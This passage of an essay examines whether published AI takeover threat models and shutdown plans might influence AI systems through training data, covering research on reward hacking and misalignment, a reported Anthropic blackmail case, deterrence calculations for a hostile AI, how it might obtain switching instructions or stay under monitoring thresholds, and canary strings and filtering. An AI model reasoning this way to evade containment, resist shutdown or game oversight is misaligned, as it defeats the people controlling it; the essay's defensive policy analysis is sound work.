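A finding by Jose and Stastny (2026) in *Shallow Beliefs* may explain some of the disagreement. They trained models on documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable, hoping that a model that later learned to cheat would not conclude it was bad in other ways. The models did speak favourably of reward hacking, but they still became broadly misaligned after learning to do it. Documents could reliably add a new association, but had unpredictable effects when they contradicted one the model already had.

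If this also holds for takeover plans, repeating the familiar idea that an AI might resist shutdown will change very little. A detailed account of a new way for AI to harm people could have more effect, because it might create an association that nobody had thought to train against. But none of these experiments used takeover plans, which assume that an AI has turned against people but mostly describe how people respond.

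### How much one document matters

Readers have told the AI Futures Project, which wrote the takeover scenario *AI 2027*, that it should not publish such stories because they might influence AI systems and so come true. The group's reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that post-training shapes a model's values much more than earlier training text does. It also calls anything the group writes "a drop in the ocean" and says that if the problem proves serious, AI companies should clean their training data, because nobody could organise the whole world to stop discussing AI risk.

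A plan of 50,000 words is about 67,000 tokens long, so it would take around 2,200 such plans to match the documents about cheating in Anthropic's experiment, and almost 900 to match the first 59 million tokens, by which point most of the change had occurred. Kutasov's team saw a significant improvement after only 14 million tokens of stories, but even that equals about 210 plans, and the training on those stories was concentrated.

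A prominent plan would also generate news articles, summaries and arguments, so the total text it contributes could be many times its own length. Every author can say that one document makes little difference, so it is better to ask, as Shevlane and Dafoe advise, what rule the whole field should follow. For takeover plans, that rule should probably still allow publication, because developers can offset the effect by adding good examples, but nobody can replace the public preparation lost if all authors kept quiet.

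The argument about post-training is weaker. The AI Futures Project supported it by pointing out that Claude 4 mostly behaved like the assistant its makers wanted and not like a robot from science fiction. Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail suggests that this was true only in the kinds of situations the model's safety training covered. Developers can train a model only on imagined takeovers, so a real opportunity to seize power might fall outside that training.

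The effect could also grow as models improve. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, one of the Anthropic researchers behind the 2025 experiment, thinks the problem may become far worse when models begin to class themselves as superhuman AI, because people have written much more negatively about superhuman AI. This prediction has not been tested directly, but it is relevant to takeover plans because they are about superhuman AI.

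Planners can take some precautions. An expert told the AI Futures Project that documents about a specific, named model are more worrying than documents about AI in general, since a later model might identify with the one it reads about. A plan can use an invented name for its rogue AI. It can also include AI systems that accept a shutdown order and help to restore services afterwards. Nobody has shown that such changes to a single document would make a difference, but they would take little effort, and a realistic plan already needs to specify which AI systems people would keep using.

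### Could an AI work out the plan by itself?

After Anthropic's 2025 experiment, a contributor to an online forum proposed a rule for publishing threat models, meaning accounts of how AI could cause harm. Under this rule, most could stay public, but people should discuss a threat model privately if it was new, was hard to think of without specialist knowledge, or described an exceptionally terrible harm.

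People often reply that keeping such plans secret is pointless, because any AI capable of taking over the world could think of whatever a person could. This argument is convincing for general ideas such as cutting the power. An AI could probably also work out that people would try to disconnect networks first, since that does less damage than cutting the power.

But a plan also contains facts that an AI could not work out by reasoning. An engineer may have decided years ago which of two cables would supply a building. If a computer generates a six-digit code at random, any system, however intelligent, has one chance in a million of guessing it at the first attempt. An AI also could not deduce which official is on duty tonight, whom she would telephone to confirm an order, or how much evidence she would demand before giving one.

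A rogue AI might still find these facts by reading an official's email, copying a contractor's drawings or persuading an employee to talk, so keeping a plan off the public internet is not enough. The most sensitive parts should not be on any computer that an escaped AI could plausibly reach. They should be kept on paper or on an isolated network, and people will have to practise using them in that form. If a company stored its switching instructions with the same cloud provider that ran its AI, the AI could read them even if no outsider could.

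The reply also assumes that the AI is brilliant. Some systems that people need to contain may be much less capable, and better at using good ideas than at coming up with them, like the attackers in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone". Even a very capable AI could save time by reading about a weakness instead of looking for it, which matters if the authorities have only hours to find all its copies.

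The strongest reason to keep threat models public is that secrecy would exclude many of the people who work on them. Researchers outside the large companies and institutes would be the last to hear of a new danger. The study by Tice and colleagues shows what they can contribute. Its test questions came from public writing on AI safety, including *AI 2027*, blog posts and podcast interviews. The team then released its documents, which let OpenAI train a larger model on them and find that the benefits mostly faded. If the threat models and the documents had circulated only among a few companies, the field might have neither the original finding nor the evidence of its limits.

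Researchers of this kind rarely need to know where a particular switch is, so a planner can describe the threat and the general response publicly while withholding facts about particular places and people. The difficult cases are new threats where sharing even the basic idea would be dangerous. For these, Gregory Lewis's advice to first approach the people who can reduce the danger seems right. However, an AI company may be both the best place to fix the problem and the place where an AI is most likely to read the message.

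### What a deterrent has to reveal

Gruetzemacher argues that credible containment can deter a hostile AI. If so, people have a reason to want the AI to know something about the plan. He does not work out how much a government should publish. His escalating series of measures borrows its structure from nuclear strategy, but he says it is less about signalling to the opponent than about keeping measures proportionate and deciding who must authorise each step.

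Disclosure could either strengthen or weaken deterrence, as a simple example with invented figures shows. Suppose an AI values a successful takeover ten times as highly as its present position and expects a failed attempt to leave it with nothing. It gains from trying only if it thinks the chance of success is above 10%.

If secret defences had reduced an AI's chance of taking over to 5%, an AI that didn't know about them might estimate its chance at 15% and make the attempt. People would probably win, but only after a destructive struggle that an announcement could have prevented. If the government credibly announced that it had defences, the AI might lower its estimate to 8% and hold back. If the government then published its switching instructions, the AI might find a way round some of them and raise its estimate to 12%.

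So the AI has to know that the measures exist, that they work and that people would use them. A government can show all this without naming a site. It can pass a public law saying who may order a shutdown. An independent inspector can confirm that operators disconnected a real data centre in a drill and brought it back into service. Hospitals and food distributors can show that they could cope with a shutdown for a stated number of days, which makes it easier to believe that leaders would order one.

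The AI does not need to know the locations, the order of the steps, the credentials or the warning signs that monitors look for, and defenders are better off if it has to guess. If a government says that it has fitted manual shutdown controls at some of its ten largest power sites, an AI would have to prepare for all ten. The exact threshold for action, unlike the general standard, should also stay private, because an AI that knew the threshold could do as much as possible without crossing it.

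Honesty about failures is harder to reconcile with deterrence. An AI that read that half the circuit-breakers had failed in a drill would learn that its chances were better than it had thought. But a government that reported only successes would soon lose credibility with its own citizens and perhaps with the AI. A reasonable compromise is to publish a failure once engineers have repaired the fault and repeated the test. Claiming to have equipment that nobody had bought would be worse than saying nothing, because an AI that could read budgets, contracts and job advertisements might notice the bluff, while the public might believe it and stop asking for the equipment.

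Even a credible threat might not deter every AI. Gruetzemacher notes that a system which expects its developers to replace it soon may take significant risks. In the example above, if the prospect of replacement cut the value of the AI's present position by 90%, the AI would gain from any attempt with more than a 1% chance of success. Few defences could convince it that its chances were that low. A developer might do more to prevent an attempt by changing what the AI expects to happen to it than by publicising another way to switch it off.

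No experiment has tested whether published containment measures would deter a capable AI. Governments still have good reason to announce that such measures exist, because citizens and the organisations that must take part need to know this, and any deterrence would be an added benefit.

### Marker strings and data filtering

An author who wants people to read a document, but not AI companies to train on it, can add a marker often called a canary string, which is a long, random sequence of characters that appears nowhere else. The author also adds a note asking developers to exclude any document containing the string. A developer who wants to comply searches the training data for the string and deletes the matching files. Researchers originally used canary strings to keep test questions out of training data, so that models could not memorise the answers.

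If a model can complete the string from its first few characters, its training data almost certainly contained the string. But a model may fail to reproduce the string even though it learned from the document, or it may have learned from a copy without the string. News reports, translations and summaries normally leave it out. The string could also draw attention to a document, since anyone who searches for it will find a collection of texts that their authors thought unsuitable for AI.

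Developers can also filter by content, which catches unmarked copies but requires a rule for deciding what to remove. The filter that Tice and colleagues used flagged about 9% of their main training text. The model trained on the remaining text did almost as well as the unfiltered one on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. But those tests did not measure whether it could help an official understand AI risk, and a model that had never read about loss of control would probably be poor at helping people plan for it.

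Filtering training data is better at preventing bad tendencies than at protecting facts. Suppose that 1,000 copies or close paraphrases of a plan are online and a filter removes 99% of them. The remaining ten will have little influence on how a model behaves, but if they all give the location of the same switch, the model may still learn it. An AI that can search the web needs only one copy, which it can find after training, when filtering no longer helps.

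Both methods depend on developers' cooperation. An author cannot make a company look for a marker, and usually cannot inspect its training data to check whether it did. Careful companies are the most likely to comply, and a company that is careless with its data may be just as careless about containing its models. Anyone can also download an open-weight model and train it further on whatever they like.

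Requiring a login for sensitive pages keeps out programs that collect training text, as long as they do not bypass the login, but it will not keep out an AI agent working through a user's account. Planners can reasonably use markers and logins for general discussion that they would prefer to keep out of training data. They should assume that an AI will eventually read any switching instructions or credentials they put online.
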